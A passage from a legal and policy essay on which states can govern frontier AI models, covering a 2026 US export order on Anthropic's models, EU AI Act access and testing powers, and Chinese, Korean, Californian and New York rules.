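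The letter covered ordinary foreign users as well as Chinese military-intelligence officers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls the choice of regulation odd and points out that Lutnick did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models would serve. Mayer Brown thinks that what the models can reportedly do gave BIS a basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but it knows of no precedent for responding with a licence requirement for every foreign person.

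The government could answer that a narrower order would not have worked. An officer in Beijing can use a virtual private network to appear to be in Ottawa, so a ban on users in China would be easy to evade. The R Street Institute argues that because users can disguise their locations, nobody can enforce export controls on a cloud service at all. It adds that nothing in the order stopped an American from sending Fable's answers to a foreigner. If such workarounds justify extending the ban from China to Canada, they would seem to justify extending it to Americans too, which an export rule can't do.

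On 18 June four members of the House, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick to ask whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that section 4817 requires before officials identify an emerging technology for control (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They also asked whether other companies' models had the same capability and whether officials had measured all of them against one standard. The department might reply that "interim" controls exist for cases too urgent to wait for such a process. That would fit Loveless's description of the government's approach as stopping the export first and arguing about the technical merits afterwards.

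### Whether an answer on a screen is an export

Even a valid licence requirement applies only to exports and similar transfers listed in the regulations. The biggest legal question is whether anything left the country when someone in Ottawa used Fable, since the model's weights stayed on the company's servers. According to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*, users abroad get access to a capability but never possess the technology.

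Lutnick's letter covered both sending the models abroad and "releasing" them to foreign nationals. The second part relies on the deemed-export rule, which treats the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States as an export to the country of that person's most recent citizenship or permanent residence. For example, if a chip company shows a controlled design to a Brazilian engineer in its Texas office, the law treats this as an export to Brazil.

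A release has to reveal the technology. When BIS revised its definitions in 2016, it said that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release, and that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release. A Brazilian engineer who walks past a locked cabinet of designs therefore hasn't received the technology in them. Fable users get replies to their questions but never see the model's weights, architecture or source code. Harvard Law Review concludes that calling this a release of the model is "a considerable stretch". Without a release, Commerce had no authority to restrict foreign users inside the United States.

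Anthropic's engineers are in a different position because some of them work directly with the weights. Harvard Law Review and Rozenshtein both argue that export law fits weights well, since whoever has the weights has the technology. The order therefore had its strongest legal basis where it applied to the company's own foreign staff. Rozenshtein points out that the company may have needed those same employees to repair the safeguards.

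BIS also took the position, in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that using software on a provider's servers is not an export as long as the provider transfers no technology or source code. Advisory opinions are the bureau's written answers to questions about how its rules apply. Companies across the industry have relied on these three, and Mayer Brown found them still on the bureau's website at the end of June 2026. An agency can change how it interprets its own rules, but BIS left these opinions in place while its department acted on the opposite view, so a company reading the website on 11 June would have had no warning.

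### Copying a model through its answers

The government would most likely reply by pointing to distillation, in which someone puts a huge number of questions to a model and trains another model on the answers. It would argue that if a foreign laboratory can copy much of a model's ability this way, access to the answers amounts to access to the technology. Anthropic cannot easily dismiss this danger, because it has often warned that foreign laboratories, including China's DeepSeek, have extracted abilities from its models by systematic questioning.

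Harvard Law Review responds by comparing a chatbot's replies to object code, the form of a program that computers run and people mostly can't read. A skilled engineer can slowly and imperfectly work backwards from object code to something like the source code, the readable form that programmers write. Yet the regulations leave object code out of the deemed-export rule. If the chance of reconstruction doesn't make object code a release, it is hard to see why the chance of distillation should make a chatbot's replies one.

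The comparison works best for foreigners inside the United States, because sending object code abroad can still count as an export. But users of a hosted model receive neither source code nor object code. Distillation also requires a very large number of queries, so the argument might support limits on heavy users or suspicious accounts, but it gives little support to a ban on the Ottawa dentist.

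### Answers as controlled technology

Rozenshtein suggests a different theory, in which the controlled item is the model's answer rather than the model. The regulations define "technology" as information necessary for developing, producing or using other controlled items, which include some equipment and software for cyberattacks. If Fable gave a user in Minsk the information needed to build such a tool, the answer itself might be controlled technology. The user would clearly have received it, so this theory avoids the problem of release.

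This theory, however, fits the letter poorly. Lutnick named the two models but did not identify particular answers or the controlled items they might help someone build. Answers that the model has not yet given are also only potential access, which BIS has said is not a release. Most of what people ask a model has nothing to do with controlled items. To justify a total ban on this theory, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters let through so many dangerous answers that only cutting off every foreign user would be enough. The legal argument therefore depends on facts that Sacks and Anthropic dispute.

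Treating access as release creates another difficulty for the government. The regulations do not apply to software that is already in wide public circulation, and Harvard Law Review sees a plausible way out for Anthropic there. If using Fable is not a release, there was no deemed export. If it is one, Anthropic had arguably released Fable to the public three days before the letter arrived. (The argument would help much less with Mythos, which only a few organisations had.)

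The administration could instead have used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the basis for most American sanctions. The Treasury already uses it to restrict some cloud services for Russia, so remote access is less of an obstacle. But the Act bars controls on "informational materials", which may well include a chatbot's answers, and the Treasury has no direct equivalent of the is-informed letter. Harvard Law Review considers this route even weaker than the one Commerce took.

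### The Remote Access Security Act

Members of Congress had noticed the problem of remote access before the letter. The US House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act* would amend the 2018 statute so that export controls also cover remote access to controlled items. Congress Docket's *Remote Access Security Act* summarises the bill's definition of remote access as a foreign person's access, through a network connection such as the internet, to an item under American jurisdiction. The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. The bill then went to the Senate Banking Committee, and neither tracker lists a later step.

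Critics of the June letter treat the bill as evidence that Commerce lacked the power it used. The sponsors of the Senate version gave this argument some support in December 2025, when they described the 2018 statute as not explicitly addressing remote access (Office of Senator McCormick, *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act*, 2025). This evidence is not decisive, because legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt about a power that already exists, and a court may give little weight to a bill that only one chamber has passed.

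Even if the bill became law, the government would still have to establish that a model is subject to export controls, because the bill covers remote access only to items that already are. Mayer Brown believes Commerce first treated a whole model as controlled technology in June 2026. A 2025 rule covered only model weights, and the Trump administration abandoned it.

### Legion LegalTech v. United States

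Anthropic complied with the letter and negotiated. The first known court challenge came from a customer, Legion LegalTech, an American company that makes litigation software and has some employees in Canada. It sued in the federal court in Washington on 23 June, claiming a contractual right to use Fable 5 and calling the model "integral to building and operating its platform", according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5 ban* (2026). The company asked the judge to cancel the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction against enforcement, The Next Web (2026) reported.

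Legion argues that Commerce exceeded its statutory authority, partly because access to a hosted model is not a release. It also argues that Fable's output is informational material, which would matter if the government relied instead on its emergency economic powers. The case would have been a good test of the home-state view, because a court can more easily hear a claim from an American company with a contract and a measurable loss than one from a foreign user with neither.

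A week after Legion sued, Lutnick withdrew the controls. No ruling or dismissal has come to light since. The government can argue that the case is moot, meaning there is no longer a live dispute to decide. Legion's best reply is that officials could reimpose the controls. In the 26 June letter, Lutnick had reserved the right to adjust the licence requirements "should circumstances change". Courts sometimes continue with a case when the defendant has stopped the disputed conduct but remains free to resume it.

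### What the next order could look like

The episode strongly supports the home-state view as a matter of practical power. One official's letter made two products unavailable worldwide within hours, without the help of a foreign government or the approval of a court. Anthropic complied even though the letter's legal basis was doubtful, because the penalties for wrongly defying it were severe and the company wanted its models back quickly. A more patient company might have won an injunction, but it would have been without its newest products during the litigation.

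The power was also blunt, because an order aimed at foreigners took the models away from Americans too, including people who used them to find and repair weaknesses in American software. The order did not cover other companies' models. If Anthropic's tests are right, an attacker abroad could have got the same results from Kimi K2.7, which a letter from Lutnick could not have switched off. The United States showed that it could control who used Anthropic's product, but not that it could keep the underlying ability from anyone.

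Commerce could make the basis for later orders clearer. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS identify the technical features that concern it and publish a control under 0Y521, a holding category on the export list for items that have no entry of their own. Such a control would apply to every developer, and a buyer abroad could read it before signing a contract. There is no public sign that Commerce has done so. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted in October that outsiders could not tell whether the unpublished voluntary framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

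Because there is no published rule or court judgment, the government can still send another letter based on the same legal theory to any developer within its reach. The R Street Institute expects later administrations to find such letters useful too. A foreign customer deciding whether to build on an American model has no legal test to consult and can only guess how the next commerce secretary will interpret "release".

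## The view that the state where a model is used can set the terms: the European Union

On a third view of AI testing, a model is a product like a car, so the state where it is used sets the conditions, and a developer that wants customers there has to meet them, wherever it is based. A customer abroad has no say in how the US government interprets its export rules, but the customer's own government can decide what companies may sell at home. For example, Japanese carmakers that want German buyers build their cars to European safety standards, and people don't generally regard this as Europe governing Japan.

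Supporters argue that the people who bear a product's risks should choose the rules for it. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) traces this idea to the recitals of the EU's AI Act, the explanatory passages before its binding text. The recitals justify covering foreign companies by the need to protect people in the Union and to hold foreign and European companies to the same standard. Some politicians also appeal to independence. *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* (Schaefer, 2026) quotes the French MEP Stéphanie Yon-Courtin as saying that Europe has no strategic autonomy "if Washington decides which AI models we are allowed to see".

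Such rules also need little enforcement abroad, because the EU can close its market to a company that ignores them. However, the AI Act's powers are weakest in the weeks before a model goes on sale, when pre-release testing happens.

### Foreign companies and foreign output

Under *Article 2* of the Act, the main rule for general-purpose models is that the Act applies to any provider that places one on the Union market, wherever the provider is based. The Act defines a provider as a company that develops a model, or has one developed, and markets it under its own name. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, argued in June that Europe did not need a new law to deal with models like Anthropic's Mythos, because "the legal text mostly already covers this".

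A second rule covers foreign providers and users of an AI system, even if they sell nothing in Europe, when someone uses the system's output in the Union. For example, if a Toronto recruitment firm ranks job applicants with an AI system and sends the ranking to a client in Lyon, the firm comes under the Act even though its staff and software are in Canada. *The EU AI Act's extra-territorial scope, part 2* (2024), an article in a data-protection journal, considers this much broader than the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, which reaches foreign companies mainly when they offer something to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour. The paper also notes that the AI Act's recital covers output "intended to be used" in the Union, while the binding provision requires only that someone uses it there. The Act might therefore cover the Toronto firm even if a client outside the Union forwarded the ranking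 to Lyon without telling it.

But the output rule applies to AI systems, not to the models inside them. A model is the trained component, and a system is the finished product built around it, such as a chatbot or a recruitment tool. The duty to evaluate a model for systemic risk falls on the model's provider, which comes under the Act by placing the model on the Union market. The ranking in Lyon therefore does not require the model's developer to evaluate anything.

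In *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, the law firm CMS found it unclear whether the Act would apply if a developer blocked its model in the EU and someone elsewhere used it to break into European computers.

### When a model reaches the market

A provider places a model on the market when it first supplies the model for distribution or use in the Union in the course of business. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* explains that this applies whether or not the customer pays, so a free chatbot counts. The definition also sets no minimum number of customers, so supplying a single bank in Milan would arguably be enough.

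The Commission interprets the definition broadly. Its *General FAQ* on the Act lists downloads, cloud services and access through an API (an interface that lets other companies' software use the model) as ways to place a model on the market. It also includes internal use if the company needs the model to provide a product or service to others, or if the use affects people's rights in the Union. For example, an American developer might keep its newest model for its own staff, who use it to run a chatbot that the company sells in Europe. On the Commission's reading, that developer might already have placed an unreleased model on the Union market.

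A court might not agree with the Commission's guidelines. The law firm Freshfields notes in *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025) that they are not binding, although the Commission will base its enforcement on them. According to the law firm Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), the final version ties every example to the Union market. A launch in California alone would therefore not be enough to bring a model under the Act.

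Article 2 exempts research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but CMS thought Project Glasswing, Anthropic's partner programme, probably did not count as such testing. If CMS was right, Anthropic could have relied on the exemption in spring 2026, when Mythos was already finding flaws in other companies' software.

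Some duties nevertheless begin before launch. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the Act's computing threshold, and it can often predict this before training ends. It must also document how it trained and tested the model, and assess systemic risks that arise from development. The Commission therefore knows that a powerful model is coming. The AI Office also expects to start talking to the developer early, but neither the notice nor these talks give the Commission's staff a right to use the model.

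### What the Commission can demand

The Act requires a provider outside the Union to appoint a representative inside it before placing a general-purpose model on the market, according to the text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 54 Authorised Representatives of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*. The representative checks that the technical documents exist, keeps copies for ten years and responds to the AI Office. If it has reason to believe that the provider is breaking the Act, it must resign and tell the AI Office why. In the Heron example, one state had customers but no local office to serve an order on. This requirement would have given it a contact, though not necessarily any assets to seize.

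Three articles then set out the Commission's powers. *Article 91*, in the European Commission's online text of the Act, lets the Commission request a provider's documents and any other information it needs to check compliance. *Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate a model if those documents are insufficient or to investigate systemic risks, and the Commission can request access to the model for this purpose. *Article 93* lets the Commission ask a provider to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall it.

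The articles use the word "request", but *Article 101* allows a provider that fails to give access to be fined up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with €50 billion in annual revenue would risk a fine of up to €1.5 billion, even if it earned little of that money in Europe.

The access can also be deeper than any the American agreements are publicly known to guarantee. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which the European Commission adopted in July, lists model weights, hosting infrastructure and every level of access that the provider's own employees have. The Commission can make the provider switch off logging so that the company cannot watch what the evaluators try.

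It is less clear whether this applies to an unreleased model. The Act defines a provider as a company that develops a model and places it on the market, so a developer that has not launched in Europe could argue that it is not yet a provider, and could also cite the exemption for testing. The Commission could reply that the duty to notify binds providers before launch, and that it cannot check how a company handles the risks of development without seeing a model in development. Both arguments are plausible, but the developer's seems stronger because the exemption is explicit, while the Commission would have to infer its power over unreleased models from duties that concern something else.

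The July regulation gives the Commission one tool that comes close to stopping a release. In urgent cases, it can order interim measures that include "preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market". The Commission must first make a prima facie finding that the provider has infringed the Act, meaning that the evidence points to a breach at first sight. A developer about to launch in Europe without having assessed its model's risks would be an obvious target. The developer might still challenge the measure in court, because the Act's articles on implementing rules provide for the Commission to set detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards, and a ban on a product is arguably more than that.

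Any order to withdraw a model would cover only the Union market. Before fining a company, the Commission must give it preliminary findings and at least 21 days to respond, and the Court of Justice can cancel the fine. Anthropic had no comparable opportunity before the American export order of June 2026 took effect.

### What the Code of Practice adds before launch

The Commission's powers are therefore clearest after a model goes on sale. The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) partly fills the gap by committing companies that sign it to settle their overall safety framework at least two weeks before placing a model on the market, and to complete a full assessment of the model's systemic risks before launch. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that this minimum standard went far beyond the industry's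 existing practice.

Signatories also promise to bring in independent outside evaluators. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), these evaluators should receive deep access, including to the versions with the fewest safety measures. A company may skip the outside evaluation if its model is similarly safe to one already shown to be safe, or if it can't find a qualified evaluator despite reasonable efforts. The company chooses the evaluator and must explain its choice.

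The AI Office sees the results in a model report, which describes the relevant evaluations and how the company ran them, and includes at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each. The report also describes the safeguards and the company's plans for developing the model over the next six months. It is due by the time the model enters the market, but the AI Office can let a company acting in good faith deliver it up to 15 business days late if the company promptly sends an interim version. Officials may therefore first see the full test results on launch day or up to three weeks later. The code gives Europeans some assurance that someone tested the model before release, but it does not give the AI Office the model itself.

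The developer's home state can also limit what the report discloses. Signatories must send it unredacted unless national security laws that apply to them require otherwise. If an American company's model has gone through the classified cyber benchmark under the June 2026 executive order, the company might have to redact the results that European officials most want to see.

Signing the code of practice is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign still has to comply with the Act and must persuade the Commission that its own methods are adequate. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reported in 2025 that Meta had refused to sign. By the summer of 2026, most of the relevant providers had signed, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. The same page describes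 dialogue as the AI Office's first tool and its formal powers as a fallback.

### How ENISA got Mythos

The Commission's attempt to see Mythos is the best test so far of how these rules work in practice. Anthropic announced the model in April 2026 and warned that its hacking abilities posed a worldwide security threat. It kept Mythos off general sale and gave a preview to a small group of mostly American organisations, including Amazon, Apple and JPMorganChase, so that they could fix their software first. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* reported that in April only Germany's cybersecurity agency confirmed it had opened talks with Anthropic about Mythos, and that the agency could not test the model.

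By 11 May the Commission had met Anthropic four or five times without getting access. LaCasse, in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, quoted Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier as saying that once the AI Office's enforcement powers began in August, the Commission would make sure it got access if it needed to. Later that month, Commission officials planned a trip to San Francisco to ask again, according to Bloomberg Law's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026). Over the following weekend, Anthropic told the Commission that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, could join Project Glasswing, as Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported on 1 June.

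Pisonero Hernández reported in *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* that the two sides still had to agree on how ENISA would keep its access secure. The American export order then blocked access from 12 June until the end of the month. The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August. In September, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5.

The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* puts ENISA's wait for Mythos at five months, counting from the April announcement. Mythos 5 came out on 9 June, so ENISA waited about three months for the version it received. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and ENISA had it within about a week. ENISA received both models after their developers had released them, Astra to the public and Mythos to selected partners, so neither case shows a European authority testing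 a model before anyone could use it.

### What law achieved and what negotiation achieved

ENISA's access grew out of an invitation to join Anthropic's own partner programme, though The Next Web presents it as one of the first clear examples of the AI Act's system at work. Article 92 of the Act gives the AI Office and the Commission the power to examine models, and there is no public sign that either made a formal request. The Next Web attributes that power to Article 55, which sets out what providers must do.

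The timing also suggests that the Commission obtained access mainly through negotiation. Anthropic made its offer two months before the Commission could have fined it for refusing. OpenAI had offered the Commission access to a cyber model in May, so its speed in September continued a policy that predated the enforcement powers. The Act applied to both companies, so it can't explain why one took a week and the other took months. Their own strategies probably mattered, and so did the US government's position. Schaefer reported in May that the White House opposed wider access to Mythos on security grounds.

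Still, the law may have made the negotiation easier. Anthropic had signed the code, wanted to keep selling in Europe and knew when the Commission's powers would begin, so it had good reason to settle early and on its own terms. The Commission has not disclosed whether pressure led to the agreement.

By August the Commission also had a fairly strong legal argument for demanding access to the model behind Mythos 5, even though Anthropic had never put Mythos on general sale. Anthropic sold its sibling, Fable 5, to the general public, and the Commission's guidance treats different stages of a model's development as a single model. If the two products count as one model with different safeguards, the sale of Fable in Europe would have let the Commission demand that access. Anthropic could reply that they are separate models because their capabilities differ in practice, and no court has had to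 decide the question.

The American order showed a more serious limit. If the Commission had already held its powers in June and had demanded access to Mythos, Anthropic would have faced a European fine for refusing and American penalties for complying. A company in that position will probably obey the government that can prosecute its executives.

Outsiders also can't tell which safeguards ENISA's test results will reflect, because neither the Commission nor Anthropic disclosed which configuration of Mythos 5 ENISA received. If ENISA finds a serious problem, the Commission may still need a formal evaluation before requesting measures to reduce the risk. Article 93 lets it request such measures when "the evaluation carried out in accordance with Article 92" raises serious concern about a systemic risk, and a test under a voluntary arrangement is not obviously such an evaluation. The Commission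 could use ENISA's findings to justify a formal evaluation. It could instead request that the provider restrict or withdraw the model, a separate power that the Act does not tie to an evaluation.

### The Brussels effect

European rules can also change products in countries where they have no legal force. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named this the "Brussels effect" in a 2012 article and expanded on it in a 2020 book, *The Brussels Effect*. A company that must meet strict European rules often finds it cheaper to sell one product worldwide than to make a separate European version, so customers in Brazil, for example, also get the European standard. Bradford calls this the *de facto* effect, and uses *de jure* for cases where other governments copy the European law.

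Bradford gives five conditions for the effect. The first is a large market, and the EU has about 450 million people. This gives the EU bargaining power over a company selling a mass-market chatbot. Market size mattered less for Mythos, because Anthropic was deliberately limiting the number of users and gave up few sales by leaving Europeans out.

The second condition is the capacity to enforce the rules, which is weak in Europe. The AI Office began enforcement with a team of 36, according to The Next Web, and some of its officials had complained in April that it was understaffed. It can appoint outside experts, but a developer may reasonably doubt that such a small office could evaluate every important model while it is still new.

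Third, the rules have to be stricter than those elsewhere, so that a company that complies with them also complies with the rules in other places. The Act is stricter than the voluntary American and British schemes. However, the code lets companies write their own criteria for when a systemic risk is acceptable, so a developer can follow a demanding procedure and still set a lenient limit.

The fourth condition, which AI models meet well, is that whatever the EU regulates can't easily move away. Banks can escape a financial rule by shifting capital to another country, but an AI developer can't move the patients of a hospital in Lyon. Because the Act applies to models sold in the EU, a developer that still wants French customers can't escape it by moving its headquarters from Paris to London.

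Bradford's last condition is that the company can't cheaply divide its product or conduct between markets. Mergers are a classic example. When the EU blocked General Electric's purchase of Honeywell in 2001, the companies could not merge in America alone, even though regulators there had approved the deal. AI models meet this condition only in part. A developer trains a model once, so a risk assessment done for EU regulators covers the same weights that customers in Nairobi use. The Act also requires adequate security for a model's physical infrastructure, so a European rule can affect how a company guards a data centre in Oregon, which benefits all its users.

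Access to a hosted model is much easier to divide by country. The developer can offer the model in Canada and withhold it in France, or apply different filters in each country. The Brussels effect is therefore likely to be strongest for work that a developer does once per model, such as risk assessment, documentation and security, and is likely to be weak for decisions about who may use the finished model. If the Commission ordered a model off the European market, the developer would have little commercial reason to withdraw it everywhere else.

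### Developers that leave or delay

One objection is that a developer can avoid the Act by not selling in Europe. PPC Land notes that, under the Commission's guidelines, a developer remains responsible for its model when another company builds it into a product, unless the developer has explicitly excluded distribution in the Union.

Yew and colleagues classify keeping products off the EU market as "avoision", conduct that complies with the letter of a law while defeating its purpose. They cite estimates that compliance can cost up to €400,000 for some systems and models, or add as much as 17% to development costs. On a billion-euro project, 17% would be €170 million, a significant expense even for a leading laboratory, while €400,000 would be negligible. The estimates cover AI projects in general, so neither is a good guide to what compliance would cost for a leading model.

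Supporters of product regulation can accept most of this. In their view, a developer that stays out of the European market has not defeated the rule, because the state of use only claimed to set conditions for sales on its own territory. A company that leaves also gives up its European revenue and lets competitors take its customers. A company that only delays its launch loses less, but the code requires little delay, since a signatory that has already done its risk assessment can launch in Europe on the same day as elsewhere.

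This reply works well for a risk that comes with the product, such as bad medical advice from a chatbot. If the developer doesn't sell the chatbot in France, French patients don't get its advice. The reply works badly for hacking because, as supporters of home-state control point out, attackers abroad can still use the model, for example against a French hospital. The hospital's security staff, meanwhile, can't use it to find the weaknesses first. European banks were in a similar position in the spring of 2026, when large American banks had Mythos and they did not.

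## Product rules in China, South Korea and American states, and the trade treaties that limit them

Chinese regulators test chatbots before the public can use them and can delay a launch until they are satisfied, whereas European officials may not see a developer's full test results until launch day. South Korea, California and New York also regulate developers based elsewhere, but mostly by making them assess and disclose the risks of their own models.

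| | Trigger | Official testing before release | Foreign developers | Domestic developers' sales abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Generative AI service offered to the mainland public | Yes, in practice | Covered, and the state can block them | Outside the 2023 rules, but export controls are on the way |
| South Korea | Risky uses, or training above 10<sup>26</sup> operations | No | Covered if they affect Korea's market or users | No exemption |
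| California | Training above 10<sup>26</sup> operations | No | No exemption | No exemption |
| New York (from January 2027) | Similar to California | No | Covered if the model has a link to the state | Covered if the model has that link |

### China's filing system

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. A service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people needs a security assessment, and its provider must file its algorithm with the authorities. The Measures set no computing threshold, so the provider of a modest image generator may have to file, while the developer of a far more powerful model that isn't offered to the mainland public does not.

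In practice, China's registration process works more like a licence, according to Bit Wise, a pseudonymous writer who interviewed Chinese lawyers in 2024 for *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*. The company sets up test accounts so that provincial officials can try the model before launch. If they dislike its behaviour, the company retrains it and they test again, sometimes over several rounds. Nobody formally fails, but the process can go on for a long time. The lawyers gave conflicting accounts of who runs the tests, and the procedure kept changing, so the details may be out of date.

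By August 2024, 190 models had been filed successfully. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which runs the filing system, counts 1,245 services by the end of October 2026 in its notice *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Another 955 applications that run on already filed models had been registered with local offices. Each application must display the name and number of the model or registration it relies on. Apple has added a page where developers can declare their compliance for generative AI apps distributed in mainland China, according to TechNode's *Apple adds generative AI compliance filings to App Store Connect in China* (2026). A Canadian app maker may therefore encounter the Chinese rules in Apple's paperwork.

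The lawyers all expected the tests to focus on political and other forbidden content. One contributor to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* (July 2026) wrote that the government did not seem to check releases for cyber or biological capabilities at all. A commentary in Compliance Week the following month suggested that Beijing could extend the existing assessment to cover them. For now, a hospital in Nairobi can learn very little from a Chinese filing about whether the model could help someone break into its network.

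The filing can still affect what the hospital gets. If a company retrains its model to satisfy the regulator and then sells the same model abroad, foreign users get the same refusals on political subjects. The effect is weaker if the company relies on a separate filter, which it can leave off outside China. Bit Wise also notes that companies might launch overseas while they wait for approval at home.

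The same rules apply to foreign services. If a service doesn't comply, the internet regulator tells other agencies under Article 20 of the measures to take "technical measures and other necessary measures", which in practice can mean blocking it. Like state C in the Heron example, China can do this even if the developer has no local office.

Since 15 July 2026, China has required providers of human-like AI companions to carry out risk assessments and ethics reviews, according to IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*. China has also widened its Cybersecurity Law. The law used to cover foreign activity that harmed critical infrastructure, and now covers any foreign conduct that endangers China's network security, according to Inside Privacy's *China amends Cybersecurity Law and incident reporting regime*. In serious cases the authorities can freeze assets. Hackers are the obvious target,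 but a foreign developer could also become a target if a hacker used its model.

### What Chinese developers may supply abroad

The 2023 measures don't regulate services that a Chinese company offers only to foreigners. Export law is starting to fill that gap. On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports (*商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号*, 2026). The proposal would ban exports of technology for generating malicious code with AI and restrict exports of technology for finding software flaws with AI.

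The ministry's test is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. Xie and Huang (2026) report in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* that installing a restricted model on servers abroad would count as an export, but letting foreigners use it through an API, a website or an app would not. The US Commerce Department made much the same distinction in its old advisory opinions, then departed from it in its June letter to Anthropic. A Chinese company that runs the model on its own cloud abroad, or publishes it as open source, would get a nearly automatic licence. Technology already in the public domain would stay outside the controls.

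Exporters who sell listed technology or license it for use abroad have had to register since the day of the proposal. Within a week, an account linked to state television reported that the developers DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them overseas (*China won’t stop its AI from going global*, 2026). The account said that companies could carry on selling "as usual" (Stan, *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, 2026).

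The Nairobi hospital would therefore notice no difference if it used a Chinese model online, but might have to wait for a Chinese licence to run a restricted model on its own machines. Beijing has considered going further. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) cites a July Reuters report that officials had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about possibly limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones.

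### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act came into force on 22 January 2026. Article 4 applies the Act to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or users in Korea, codifying the effects principle. The Act covers an American developer with Korean customers even if it has no staff or servers in Korea.

The Act's duties depend mainly on what an AI system is used for and how much computation went into training it. Systems that help decide on matters such as loans, hiring or medical care are subject to extra duties, including human oversight. The government's decree sets the training threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten times the EU's figure. Developers of systems above that threshold must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, monitor safety incidents and send the results to the science ministry.

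The ministry receives a report but has no right to test the model before launch. If it finds or suspects a breach, it can demand documents and inspect the company's premises, and then order the company to stop or correct the breach. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) found similar limits across places that host no leading developer. None of those outside the EU puts a binding duty on model developers to have their models evaluated, and nearly all the testing bodies lack the power to act on their own results.

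Foreign companies without a Korean office must appoint a local representative if they are large enough, for instance by averaging a million daily users in Korea. The representative submits the safety results and answers to the ministry, and the law treats its breaches as the company's own. But the maximum fine for failing to appoint one, or for ignoring a corrective order, is 30 million won, or about $20,000. The government also promised at least a year's grace before imposing fines. Since a large developer could easily pay the fine, one that complies probably does so to protect its business and reputation in Korea.

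The Act doesn't address Korean developers that sell only abroad. Its safety duties seem to apply wherever the customers are, because they depend on the amount of computing used in training, and the developer would do both the training and the risk management in Korea. A buyer in Vietnam might benefit from that risk management but would have no right to see the report.

### California and New York

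California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses the same figure of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Any developer above it must publish a report on a new model by the time of release. Developers that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a safety framework, and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. They must also send the state's emergency office regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, which is the closest California comes to examining unreleased models. All developers covered by the law must report serious safety incidents to the same office within 15 days. If an incident puts lives in immediate danger, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The larger developers face penalties of up to $1 million per breach.

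Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The bill originally barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which was the only part that resembled a power over releases. The agreed version dropped that ban and brought the act closer to California's law. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

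Neither state can test a model before release or order a company to hold it back. Their influence abroad comes from the safety reports that developers publish. A bank in Toronto can read a Californian report as easily as a bank in Los Angeles can, and a developer has little reason to write a different version for Canadians.

New York's law applies to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. California's SB 53 defines a developer by what it has trained and a release as making the model available to a third party, but neither definition specifies a location. Read literally, the law covers a San Francisco company that releases a model only in Canada and a Hangzhou laboratory that has never had a Californian customer.

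### What the Constitution allows a state to do

The US Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate trade among the states and with foreign countries. Courts have long inferred that states may not obstruct such trade, even where Congress has passed no law. Opponents of state AI rules hope to use this doctrine, known as the dormant Commerce Clause. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, partly on the ground that they unlawfully regulate interstate commerce.

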